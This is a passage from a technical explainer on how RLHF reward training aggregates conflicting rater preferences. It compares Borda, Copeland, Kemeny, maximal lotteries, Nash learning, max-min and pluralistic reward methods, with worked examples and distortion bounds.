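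We next add a near-copy of each response, with $\varepsilon$ a small positive number: D′ at $(2-\varepsilon,1)$, E′ at $(1-\varepsilon,1)$, and F′ at $(-\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$. The majority values both features equally, so it values F′ at $-\varepsilon+2\varepsilon=\varepsilon$ and F at 0. The minority wants as little of the first feature as possible and is indifferent to the second, so it also values F′ at $\varepsilon$ and F at 0. All raters therefore prefer F′ to F.

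With the copies added, each original comparison appears four times in almost the same form, so the best weights stay close to $(0.27,\,0)$. These weights give F′ a score of about $-0.27\varepsilon$ and F a score of 0, so F ranks above F′ even though every rater prefers F′.

To correct this, the second weight would have to be more than half the first, which would worsen the fit on the twelve contested comparisons between different groups of responses. It would also barely reduce the loss on F′ against F. The loss depends on how confidently the model predicts each answer, and these two responses are so similar that any reasonable weights give them nearly equal scores. Even a unanimous preference between them therefore has little effect on the fit.

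(The published proof shifts F′ by less than $\varepsilon$ in the second feature, in which case raters who value both features equally would prefer F. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof has an incorrect parameter value that can be corrected. The shift of $2\varepsilon$ used here comes from Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.)

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) suggests viewing training as fitting comparisons with weights of limited overall size. The limit arises because, when raters disagree, any large score gap incurs a heavy loss from the raters on the wrong side of it. Most of the limited weight goes to fitting comparisons that resemble many others or that involve very different responses.

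Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists beyond linear rewards, for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have a suitable upper limit. The examples have to include more responses as the model becomes more flexible. Their construction for polynomials of degree $k$ uses $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. A flexible enough model can therefore avoid the problem for any given set of responses, but no fixed degree of flexibility is enough for every dataset. The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training data ever look like these examples.

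Hollender and Kraiczy accept that a large group of raters will hardly ever be unanimous, but they apply the result to constitutional AI, treating each written principle as a rater. With only a few principles, unanimity is common, and the failure means that a response can be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward.

They also find that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The rewards can still contradict a majority ranking. No real dataset is so regular, but developers could bring their data closer to this condition by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

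### A Copeland rule that respects unanimity

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that a linear reward trained on majority labels reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. But it also proves that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only majority labels. When no linear reward can express the majority ranking, any linear rule has to reverse at least one pair. Majority labels don't record the size of each majority, so the rule may reverse a pair on which everyone agreed.

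The proposed remedy therefore uses both kinds of information. It has an unwieldy name, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (Pareto optimality is the economists' term for respecting unanimity), and works as follows:

1. List every pair on which all raters agree, and count each response's majority wins.
2. For first place, try the responses in order of their number of wins. For each one, check whether any weights $\theta$ would rank it first while respecting every unanimous pair. Give first place to the first response that passes.
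3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first place fixed, and continue down the ranking.

Each check is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly, and ranking $m$ responses takes on the order of $m^2$ checks. The rule satisfies unanimity by design. It returns the majority ranking if a linear reward can express it, and puts first any response that more than half of the raters rank first. The winning response still wins if a rater moves it up.

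These guarantees assume that each rater's own ranking fits a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous pair, and the rule then returns nothing. Noise can also hide unanimous agreement. If 100 raters all prefer one response but each has a 1% chance of marking the wrong one, the labels have only a 37% chance of being unanimous. The rule also produces only a ranking and doesn't determine the gaps between scores, which policy training depends on.

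Rawat compared the two methods in a simulation of the six-response example, with 60% of raters of one type and 40% of the other, and $\varepsilon=0.01$. He varied the number of comparisons per pair from 5 to 2,000 and repeated each setting with thirty random seeds. These are the results at 2,000 comparisons per pair:

| Method | Runs that reversed the unanimous pair | Runs that missed the majority ranking | Response usually ranked first | Minority's utility from that response |
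|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 100% | 100% | D | −2 |
| Constrained Copeland rule | 0% | 0% | D | −2 |

Bradley–Terry's failure rates rose to 100% as the data grew, so a lack of data does not explain the failures. The constrained rule never reversed the unanimous pair, and with 100 or more comparisons per pair it found the majority ranking in every run.

Rawat built the profile from the proof, so the theorem predicts total failure. The simulation confirms the mathematics on a finite sample but cannot show how often the failure happens elsewhere. It also slightly favours the constrained rule. Rawat added noise to the labels, and if his noise setting multiplies differences in utility, as is usual, each rater would pick F′ over F only 62% of the time. Five such labels are too few to identify a unanimous preference reliably, so he must have given the rule that preference as a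 known constraint.

The stakes in the example are also small, because the reversed pair is at the bottom of the majority's ranking and each rater values F′ only 0.01 more than F. Respecting unanimity is not meant to help a minority, and it did not help the 40% here, since both methods put D first, the minority's least favourite of the six.

Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real raters. They used data from the Habermas Machine project, where people in groups of five each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a discussion topic. They fitted one linear reward with 768 features to 2,000 statements on 500 questions. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the pairs with a non-unanimous majority. Borda with a separate score for each statement would also reverse some of the non-unanimous majorities, but none of the unanimous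 pairs.

They then fitted the weights with a linear program that directly penalises reversals of unanimous and majority preferences. It reversed 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the others. Both methods produce linear rewards from the same features, so most of the Bradley–Terry reversals were avoidable, and the reversals were due to the loss as much as to the restriction to linear rewards. However, all these rates were measured on the rankings used for fitting. With 768 weights and only 2,000 statements, either method could do considerably worse on new statements.

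## Other ways to combine conflicting preferences

If the loss determines the voting rule, developers who dislike Borda's results can look for a loss that produces a different rule. They can also avoid giving each response a single score, either by training the policy directly on pairwise preferences or by using several reward models. In the running example, some of these methods always produce A, some favour B, and some produce both.

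### Losses designed to imitate Copeland and Kemeny

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a rater orders a pair the other way. In the running example, the ranking A, B, C has 98 disagreements, because each of the 49 raters reverses two of its pairs. B, A, C has 100, B, C, A has 102, and every ranking with C above B has at least 198.

Kemeny therefore gives the same result as Copeland here. Both rules always put a Condorcet winner first, but they differ on cycles. For the 23 raters from the first section, whose majorities form an uneven cycle, Copeland gives a three-way tie. Kemeny gives the ranking B, C, A, which has 30 disagreements, compared with 32 for C, A, B and 36 for A, B, C.

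A count of disagreements is hard to train on, because it stays constant under small changes to the scores and then jumps. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace it with a smooth curve. Let $\Delta$ be the first response's score minus the second's, and let $y$ be 1 if the rater prefers the first response and −1 otherwise. Their Soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is

$$L_{\text{Kem}}=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{y\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

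The loss is near 0 when the scores clearly agree with the rater, near 1 when they clearly disagree, and ½ when the scores are equal. The temperature $\tau$ sets how gradually the loss changes between these values. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the loss becomes a plain count of disagreements. An and colleagues prove that the best fits then approach a Kemeny ranking or, if the reward model cannot express one, the closest ranking it can express.

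The proof assumes that a best fit exists. The running example has none when the scores are freely adjustable, because moving A, B and C further apart always lowers the loss. Majority labels caused the same problem earlier, and a penalty on large scores solves it here too.

An and colleagues do include a penalty in their other loss, Soft Copeland:

$$L_{\text{Cop}}=-y\,\tanh\!\Big[\kappa\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

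The first term levels off once a pair is clearly ordered, and a larger $\kappa$ makes it level off sooner. For a single pair, An and colleagues prove that the majority's choice gets the higher score. This doesn't establish the Copeland rule, because each score appears in several pairs. They also show that a smoothed count of how many other responses each response outscores, using the learned scores, approaches a Copeland count. But that would be true of any distinct scores, including those from Bradley–Terry training.

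Soft Copeland moves from the Borda rule to the Kemeny rule as the smoothing decreases. With very little smoothing, each comparison adds a fixed amount to the total loss if the scores contradict the rater and subtracts the same amount if they agree. The total is therefore lowest when disagreements are fewest, which is the Kemeny rule. With heavy smoothing, the first term of the loss is almost a straight line, and the best scores follow the Borda order. In the running example with $\kappa=1$, A ranks first only if $\lambda\tau^2$ is below about 0.0012. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, $\tau$ must be below about 0.35.

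An and colleagues tested the Soft Copeland and Soft Kemeny losses on synthetic preferences over five, seven and nine alternatives, with one free score per alternative. Some preferences followed a single utility scale, some were nearly tied and some formed cycles. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable but was erratic near ties. Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did.

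Bradley–Terry also stayed far from the Kemeny ranking when the preferences followed a single scale. This is puzzling because Borda, Copeland and Kemeny should all agree in that case if larger differences in utility produce larger majorities. Sampling noise or incomplete optimisation may therefore account for some of the reported advantage. An and colleagues did not train a language model with either loss.

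### Maximal lotteries

Any loss that produces one score per response has to break a preference cycle somewhere. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing a probability mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

To find the mix, imagine a game in which two players each name a response. The first player's payoff is the majority margin, meaning the share of raters who prefer the first player's response minus the share who prefer the second's. One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. These are the first player's payoffs in the running example:

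| First player's response | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | −0.02 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | −0.02 | −1.00 | 0 |

A mix is a maximal lottery if its expected payoff is at least zero against every response. Giving A all the probability meets this condition. Any mix that gives B or C some probability has a negative expected payoff against A, so no other mix is a maximal lottery. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner always gets all the probability.

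With three equal groups in a cycle, every majority has a margin of one third. Suppose a mix names A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its payoffs are

$$\text{against A: }\tfrac{c-b}{3},\qquad \text{against B: }\tfrac{a-c}{3},\qquad \text{against C: }\tfrac{b-a}{3}$$

None of the three can be negative, so $c\ge b$, $a\ge c$ and $b\ge a$. Only equal probabilities satisfy all three conditions, so each response gets one third.

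In an uneven cycle of three responses, a maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. For the 23 raters, the margins are 1 vote for A over B, 3 for B over C and 7 for C over A, so the lottery gives 3/11 to A, 7/11 to B and 1/11 to C. If one of the two raters who ranked C, B, A moves B up to first place, B's margin over C rises to 5, but B's probability falls from 64% to 54%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists maximal lotteries as failing monotonicity, the condition that raising a response in someone's ranking should never make it less likely.

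*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* supports maximal lotteries by citing a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that they are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions. Adding exact copies of a response does not affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that near-copies can. In the running example, a new version of A that every rater found slightly better would take all of A's probability.

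### Nash learning from human feedback

No one can write out a payoff table for every possible text. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for the same solution by training. In place of scores, it uses a preference model, a function that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first. Such a model can represent a cycle. The training objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that does best against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

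$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery.

Developers approximate it by self-play. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them with each other or with responses from an earlier version of the policy, and training makes the winners more likely. The cycle repeats with the updated policy. The main difference from using a fixed reward is that the competing responses change as the policy does.

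The running example shows why that matters. If the policy produces C with probability $c$, A's win rate against the policy's own responses exceeds B's by

$$0.01-0.5c$$

At the start, when all three responses are equally likely, training favours B because it always beats C and so has a higher win rate than A. Training also makes C rarer, and once C's probability drops below 2%, A has the advantage. Borda had the same 2% threshold in the previous section, but for a fixed sample of responses rather than one that changes during training.

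In practice, developers also penalise both policies for moving away from the starting policy. With a penalty of strength $\eta$, each response's probability in the solution is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\eta}$, where $P(y\succ\pi)$ is its win rate against the policy. If A, B and C start equally likely, A overtakes B only when $\eta$ is below about 0.08. A's probability is 73% at $\eta=0.01$ and reaches 99% at about 0.002. A narrow majority therefore fully determines the policy's choice only when the penalty is very weak.

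*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The only prompt asked for a favourite colour out of red, blue and green. Each made-up population provided 2,048 comparisons, each from a randomly drawn member. One copy of the model was trained in the standard way with a reward model, and another with a self-play method called SPO.

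In the first population, three of five people ranked blue first, but red had the higher Borda score. Standard training produced red almost every time, while self-play produced blue. When green was removed from the options, standard training switched to blue and self-play still produced blue. When preferences formed a three-way cycle, self-play produced each colour about 33% of the time, while standard training settled on green, although green was no more popular than the other colours.

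These results closely match the theory, as expected with one prompt and three single-word answers. They don't show how well self-play finds the solution when responses are long and the preference model must compare pairs unlike any in its data. The next section covers another argument for Nash learning, its guarantees about average utility.

### Matching the population's shares

If two of the 51 raters who rank A first changed their ranking to B, C, A, the maximal lottery would switch from always choosing A to always choosing B. Kim and colleagues object that a bare majority fully determines the outcome and that a tiny change in the data reverses it. Standard training has the same faults when there are only two responses and no penalty.

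One proposal is that a response's probability should be at least some fraction $\alpha$ of the share of raters who rank it first. At $\alpha=1$, the probabilities equal the shares. The proposal would also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that no group short of the entire population can make its favourite certain. Borda fails this second test because A's supporters, who are 51% of the raters, can make A win outright by misreporting, as shown earlier.

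Random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and produces their favourite response, satisfies both conditions. In the running example, it gives A 51% of the time and B 49%. However, it requires knowing everyone's first choice, which can't always be worked out from pairwise shares. For example, two populations in the first section split evenly on every pair, but B is nobody's first choice in the population with two opposite rankings and the first choice of a third of raters in the population with all six rankings.

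Kim and colleagues therefore work out all the combinations of first-choice shares that could have produced the observed comparisons, then choose a policy close to those combinations. In the running example, only one combination is possible. Nobody ranks C first, because everyone prefers B to it. Only 51% prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A, so at most 51% can rank A first and at most 49% can rank B first. Since the shares must add up to 100%, they must be exactly 51% and 49%. The example with three equal groups also allows only one combination, one third each. Developers who want something between proportionality and majority rule can adjust a setting that moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner.

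The method considers only first choices, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so a response that everybody ranks second may never appear. It is also unclear how much an individual gains from proportional randomness. Under a 51–49 mix, a random rater gets their favourite 50.02% of the time, slightly less than the 51% they would get if the policy always produced A. However, the chance of getting their last choice improves, falling from 49% to 25%.

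### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the egalitarian principle of judging an outcome by how the worst-off group fares. Their method first learns a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$, then chooses the policy with the highest reward for whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

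They find the groups by expectation-maximization. Starting from a guess at each group's reward model, the algorithm assigns each rater to the group whose model best fits their answers, refits each model to the comparisons made by its group's raters, and repeats. This requires knowing which answers came from the same rater and having enough answers from each. In the running example, one comparison of A with B is enough to place a rater, but a comparison of B with C doesn't help because both groups prefer B.

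Suppose each rater gets a utility of 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their last:

| Response | Group of 51 | Group of 49 | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the policy must always give the same response, max-min picks B, the only response that gives both groups some utility. If the policy can mix responses, producing A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time gives each group an average utility of 4/3. This is the highest possible minimum, compared with 1 from B alone. In the three-way cycle, with the same utilities, max-min produces each response one third of the time.

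*MPO* (2025) describes max-min training as a generalisation of the more familiar method of training on a weighted sum of several rewards. Max-min uses the weights that make the best achievable sum as low as possible. In the example, these are two thirds for the larger group's reward and one third for the smaller group's, which give A and B the same weighted sum, 4/3.

This calculation does not use the group sizes. The answer would be the same if one group had 99 members and the other had one, so the result depends heavily on who counts as a group, and developers have to choose how many groups the algorithm looks for.

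A more basic difficulty is that comparisons reveal only differences between a group's scores. Adding 2 to all of the smaller group's utilities, which gives 4 for B, 3 for C and 2 for A, would leave the data unchanged. But the larger group would then always be worse off or tied, so max-min would produce A with certainty. Pairwise comparisons don't provide the common zero point and common unit that developers need to tell which group is worse off.

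Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and on Tulu2-7B, a larger open model. They proved that a single reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences.

### Votes among personal reward models

Once each rater or group has its own reward model, developers can apply any voting rule to the models' rankings. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds a "jury" of such models. Each juror's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. Only the weights differ between jurors, so adding a juror takes only a few comparisons. For each prompt, the language model proposes several responses, each juror's model ranks them, and an explicit vote decides which one the user sees.

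Freedman tried this with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She chose by hand the weights they gave to six moral values, such as care, equality and authority. Models fitted to 20 comparisons from each rater ranked 86 to 91% of new pairs as that rater would. Juries of 30 then voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, with 200 random juries for each combination of question and century.

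In seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from one century, plurality (most first places), Borda, instant runoff and Copeland each elected the same response most often. With jurors from all three centuries, the four rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, for instance, plurality and instant runoff usually chose one response, while Borda and Copeland usually chose another.

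The average correlation between raters doesn't seem to be a good guide to whether aggregation rules will disagree. Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when juries are diverse, but her figures make this less clear. The 20th-century jurors' rankings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.08 to 0.09 on average, nearly as low as the 0.01 to 0.06 in the mixed juries, yet all four rules agreed on every question. Both disagreements within a single century came from the 21st, where the correlations were much higher, at 0.40 and 0.49. With three questions, this pattern could easily be chance.

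### Predicting a mean and a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in the paper of that name. It needs only the comparisons, whereas training separate models for separate raters also requires records of who made each one. The reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and a wide distribution is a sign that people may value the response very differently.

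In the commonest version, the reward is normally distributed with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The predicted chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The same gap in means produces a near-unanimous preference if the spreads are small and an almost even split if they are large.

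This extra freedom lets the model fit the running example, which Bradley–Terry could not:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 40 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 |

With these values, the model predicts that 50.8% of raters prefer A to B, 51.2% prefer A to C, and 99.8% prefer B to C. Every prediction is within about 0.2 percentage points of the true share, whereas each Bradley–Terry prediction was off by 18 points. A has the highest mean but also a very large spread, which correctly identifies it as the response that divides people. Developers still have to decide how to use the mean and spread. Choosing the highest mean selects A, while subtracting even a small multiple of the spread from each mean selects B. The model still cannot predict a cycle of majority preferences, because it predicts a majority only for the response with the higher mean, and means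 cannot form a loop.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons do not uniquely determine the means and spreads. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number.

Their solution adds two "anchor" labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. If the probabilities of exceeding them are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

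$$s=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=t_1+s\,z_1$$

For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which several people or language models had judged each pair. They took the anchor labels from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. These are some of the accuracies for reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B:

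| Training data | Test set | Bradley–Terry | Mean and spread | With Skywork anchors | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 63.0% | 61.4% |

Predicting a spread made little difference without anchors. Models with anchors were 3 to 10 points more accurate than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench. Their gains on PPE-P were small, and the anchored models trained on MultiPref did worse there than Bradley–Terry.

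Fang and colleagues say the improvement comes from the anchors resolving the ambiguity. But neither kind of ambiguity they identify changes how responses rank, whether by mean or by mean minus a multiple of the spread. The anchors also add the opinions of strong outside models, which the baselines did not receive, and that alone might explain much of the gain. A fairer test would give Bradley–Terry the same labels.

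They also used the reward models to train a small policy and scored the results on 500 prompts with a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b. Policies trained with the anchored models kept improving or held steady, while those trained with the plain mean-and-spread model, or with Bradley–Terry on majority labels, soon got worse as they learned to exploit errors in the reward. When they instead used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, penalising a response's spread raised the scores. This suggests that the spread helps identify unreliable rewards. UltraRM-13b gives each response only a single score, so the experiment can't show whether people who disagree are better served.

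### Sets of reward models that match the pairwise shares

A spread shows that people disagree about a response but not which opinions go together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train a small set of ordinary reward models and give each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of raters who do. Formally, a set is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if

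$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^{*})^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\hat p$ is the weight of the models that prefer the first response, $p^*$ is the share of raters who prefer it, and the average is over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting policy.

The running example needs only two models, one ranking A, B, C with weight 0.51 and the other ranking B, C, A with weight 0.49. The three-way cycle needs three models with equal weights. Developers train a separate policy on each model. They can then show users several answers, merge the answers into one, let each user choose a policy, or sample policies according to their weights. In the running example, sampling would give roughly the same 51–49 mix as random dictatorship.

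The method doesn't require rater identities, but the models it finds may not correspond to real groups. If every pair splits evenly, two models with opposite rankings match the data, and so do six models, one for each possible ranking. In the running example, however, the shares allow only one answer. Everyone prefers B to C, so each rater puts A above both, between them or below both. Because A gets the same 51% share against B as against C, no rater puts A between them.

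Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known shares, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Approximate calibration, however, needs few models. Suppose each of $k$ models copies the preferences of a randomly chosen rater, and we weight the models equally. The expected squared error on a pair is then $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of 25 models therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. This proves that such a set exists, but we can't build it this way because nobody observes the raters' complete preferences.

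Halpern and colleagues build a set by adding one model at a time, training each on the error left by the previous ones and then adjusting its weight. They report that these sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model. This baseline is weaker than it sounds because the comparison treats a single model as predicting that either everyone or no one prefers a response. In the running example, the best such model has a mean squared error of 0.16, while a Bradley–Terry model, which also gives probabilities, has an error of only about 0.03.

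Calibration is also hard to measure. With three raters per pair, chance variation adds about 0.08 to the squared error on a 51–49 split. This noise affects every set equally, so it shouldn't change which set looks best on average, but it can hide real differences in a small dataset.

A calibrated set might include a reward model that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues define a model's disagreement score as the chance that it and a random rater order a random pair differently. They prove that models scoring far above the lowest possible value can have only limited total weight, and that removing them does limited harm to calibration.

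The guarantee is useful only when raters mostly agree. If the lowest possible score is 5%, models in a perfectly calibrated set that disagree with raters more than 25% of the time have at most a quarter of the weight. In the running example, the lowest possible score is 33%, and even a limit of half the weight applies only to models that disagree more than 98% of the time, so the theorem excludes almost no models.

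### The methods compared

The table assumes very little smoothing for the first method and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For max-min, it uses utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

| Method | Input needed | Output | Three equal groups in a cycle | The 51–49 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Kemeny or Soft Copeland | Comparisons | One score per response | One of three tied rankings, chosen arbitrarily | A, B, C |
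| Maximal lottery or Nash learning | Pairwise shares, or a model that predicts them | Mix of responses | One third each | Always A |
| Population-proportional policy | Pairwise shares | Mix of responses | One third each | 51% A, 49% B |
| Max-min over groups | Several comparisons per identified rater, number of groups, comparable utilities | Mix of responses | One third each | One third A, two thirds B (B if it cannot mix) |
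| Vote among personal reward models | Several comparisons per identified rater, a voting rule | One response | Tie under Borda and Copeland | A under Copeland, B under Borda |
| Mean and spread | Comparisons, plus anchors to fix the scale | Distribution of scores per response | Cannot reproduce all three majorities | A has the highest mean and by far the largest spread |
| Pairwise-calibrated set | Comparisons, preferably several raters per pair | Several weighted reward models | Three models with equal weights | Two models with weights 0.51 and 0.49 |

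## Comparing rules by the welfare they can lose

The methods in the table above give different answers to the 51–49 split, and some principle supports each of them. Another way to judge them is by whether they choose the response that leaves raters best off on average. Which response does so depends on how much each rater gains or loses, but a comparison records only which response a rater prefers.

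### The same rankings with different stakes

Here are two sets of utilities for the running example, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both fit the same rankings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: group of 51 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First set: group of 49 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | 0.51 | 0.949 | 0.245 |
| Second set: group of 51 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second set: group of 49 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| **Average** | 0.951 | 0.541 | 0.466 |

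In the first set, A's supporters would be nearly as happy with B, while the other group gets nothing from A, so B is much better. In the second set, the reverse is true, so A is better. If raters always pick the response they value more, both populations produce the same comparisons.

A rule that always gives the same response therefore does badly in one of the two cases. Copeland and maximal lotteries pick A, which yields 0.51 in the first case, where B would yield 0.949. Borda picks B, which yields 0.541 in the second case, where A would yield 0.951. Tossing a coin between A and B yields about 0.73 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

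### Distortion

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this kind of loss in 2006. Let $W(y)$ be the average utility of response $y$ over all raters, and $W(\pi)$ the average utility of the policy $\pi$ that a rule produces. The rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\max_y W(y)}{W(\pi)}$$

A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best response, while one with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half the highest possible average welfare.

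With rankings alone, the measure is too harsh to be useful. In the running example, the 51 raters might value all three responses at almost nothing while the 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. Choosing A would then produce almost no welfare, and choosing B would be just as bad if only the 51 cared which response was chosen. Borda therefore has infinite distortion, and so does every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner.

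Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get finite answers by assuming that raters make mistakes in a particular way. Each rater has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ measures how closely a rater's choices follow their utilities, and it is the same for everyone. (In the previous section it stood for the strength of a penalty.) Raters who care little about a difference now answer almost at random, so the pairwise shares partly reflect how much people care. With $\eta=4.6$, for instance, the first set of utilities gives A a 32% share against B, and the second gives it 69%. Borda and maximal lotteries then pick the better response in both cases.

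The shares provide less information as choices become sharper. At $\eta=50$, A's share against B is 50.7% under the first set and 51.3% under the second. Under both sets, Borda picks B and maximal lotteries pick A, as they did with error-free raters.

### How much each rule can lose

Even with unlimited data, raters' errors may not reveal which response has the highest average utility. Suppose that 18.7% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With $\eta=4.6$, a rater in the minority picks the special response over any other 99% of the time, while a rater in the majority picks the other response only 61% of the time, because the two values are close. Overall, every pair of responses splits evenly. The special response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but single comparisons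 can't distinguish it from the rest. A rule can therefore only choose arbitrarily, and with many responses it will nearly always choose the wrong one.

By making the majority's stakes smaller still, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses. For large $\eta$ this is about $\eta/2$. Maximal lotteries, and hence Nash learning from human feedback, achieve exactly this figure.

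The proof for Nash learning is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $\tfrac14$, and its average slope between 0 and $\eta$ is $\ell=(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, these two slopes give

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v))-\tfrac12\ \le\ \eta\left(\tfrac14u-\ell v\right)$$

Let $u$ be a rater's utility from the Nash policy's response and $v$ their utility from the best response. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any fixed alternative, so the left-hand side averages at least zero over raters. The right-hand side must too, so the best response's average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's, which is the ratio in the formula above.

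Standard reward training without a penalty picks the Borda winner. The proof of Borda's upper bound uses the inequality twice, so the bound is the square of the formula, or about $\eta^2/4$ for large $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues also prove that Borda's distortion is at least about $\eta$, twice the best possible figure, so the true value lies between these two bounds.

The size of $\eta$ is easier to judge from the mistakes it implies:

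| Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | $\eta$ | Chance of picking the worse response when the gap is 0.1 | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 45% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 39% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 33% | 3.46 | 12.0 |

Gölz and colleagues use the 1% figure as an illustration, not a measurement of real raters. They call 2.34 "quite reasonable" for a worst case.

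The guarantee improves as raters become less reliable. When $\eta$ is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so each pairwise share differs from 50% by an amount almost proportional to the average difference in utility. But the guarantee assumes unlimited data. At $\eta=0.1$, even the largest possible difference in utility produces only a 52.5% majority, and a developer would need a great many comparisons to detect smaller differences.

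The same bounds apply to public leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, that rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. For large $\eta$, another model on the list could be about $\eta$ times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one.

### Reading a worst-case bound

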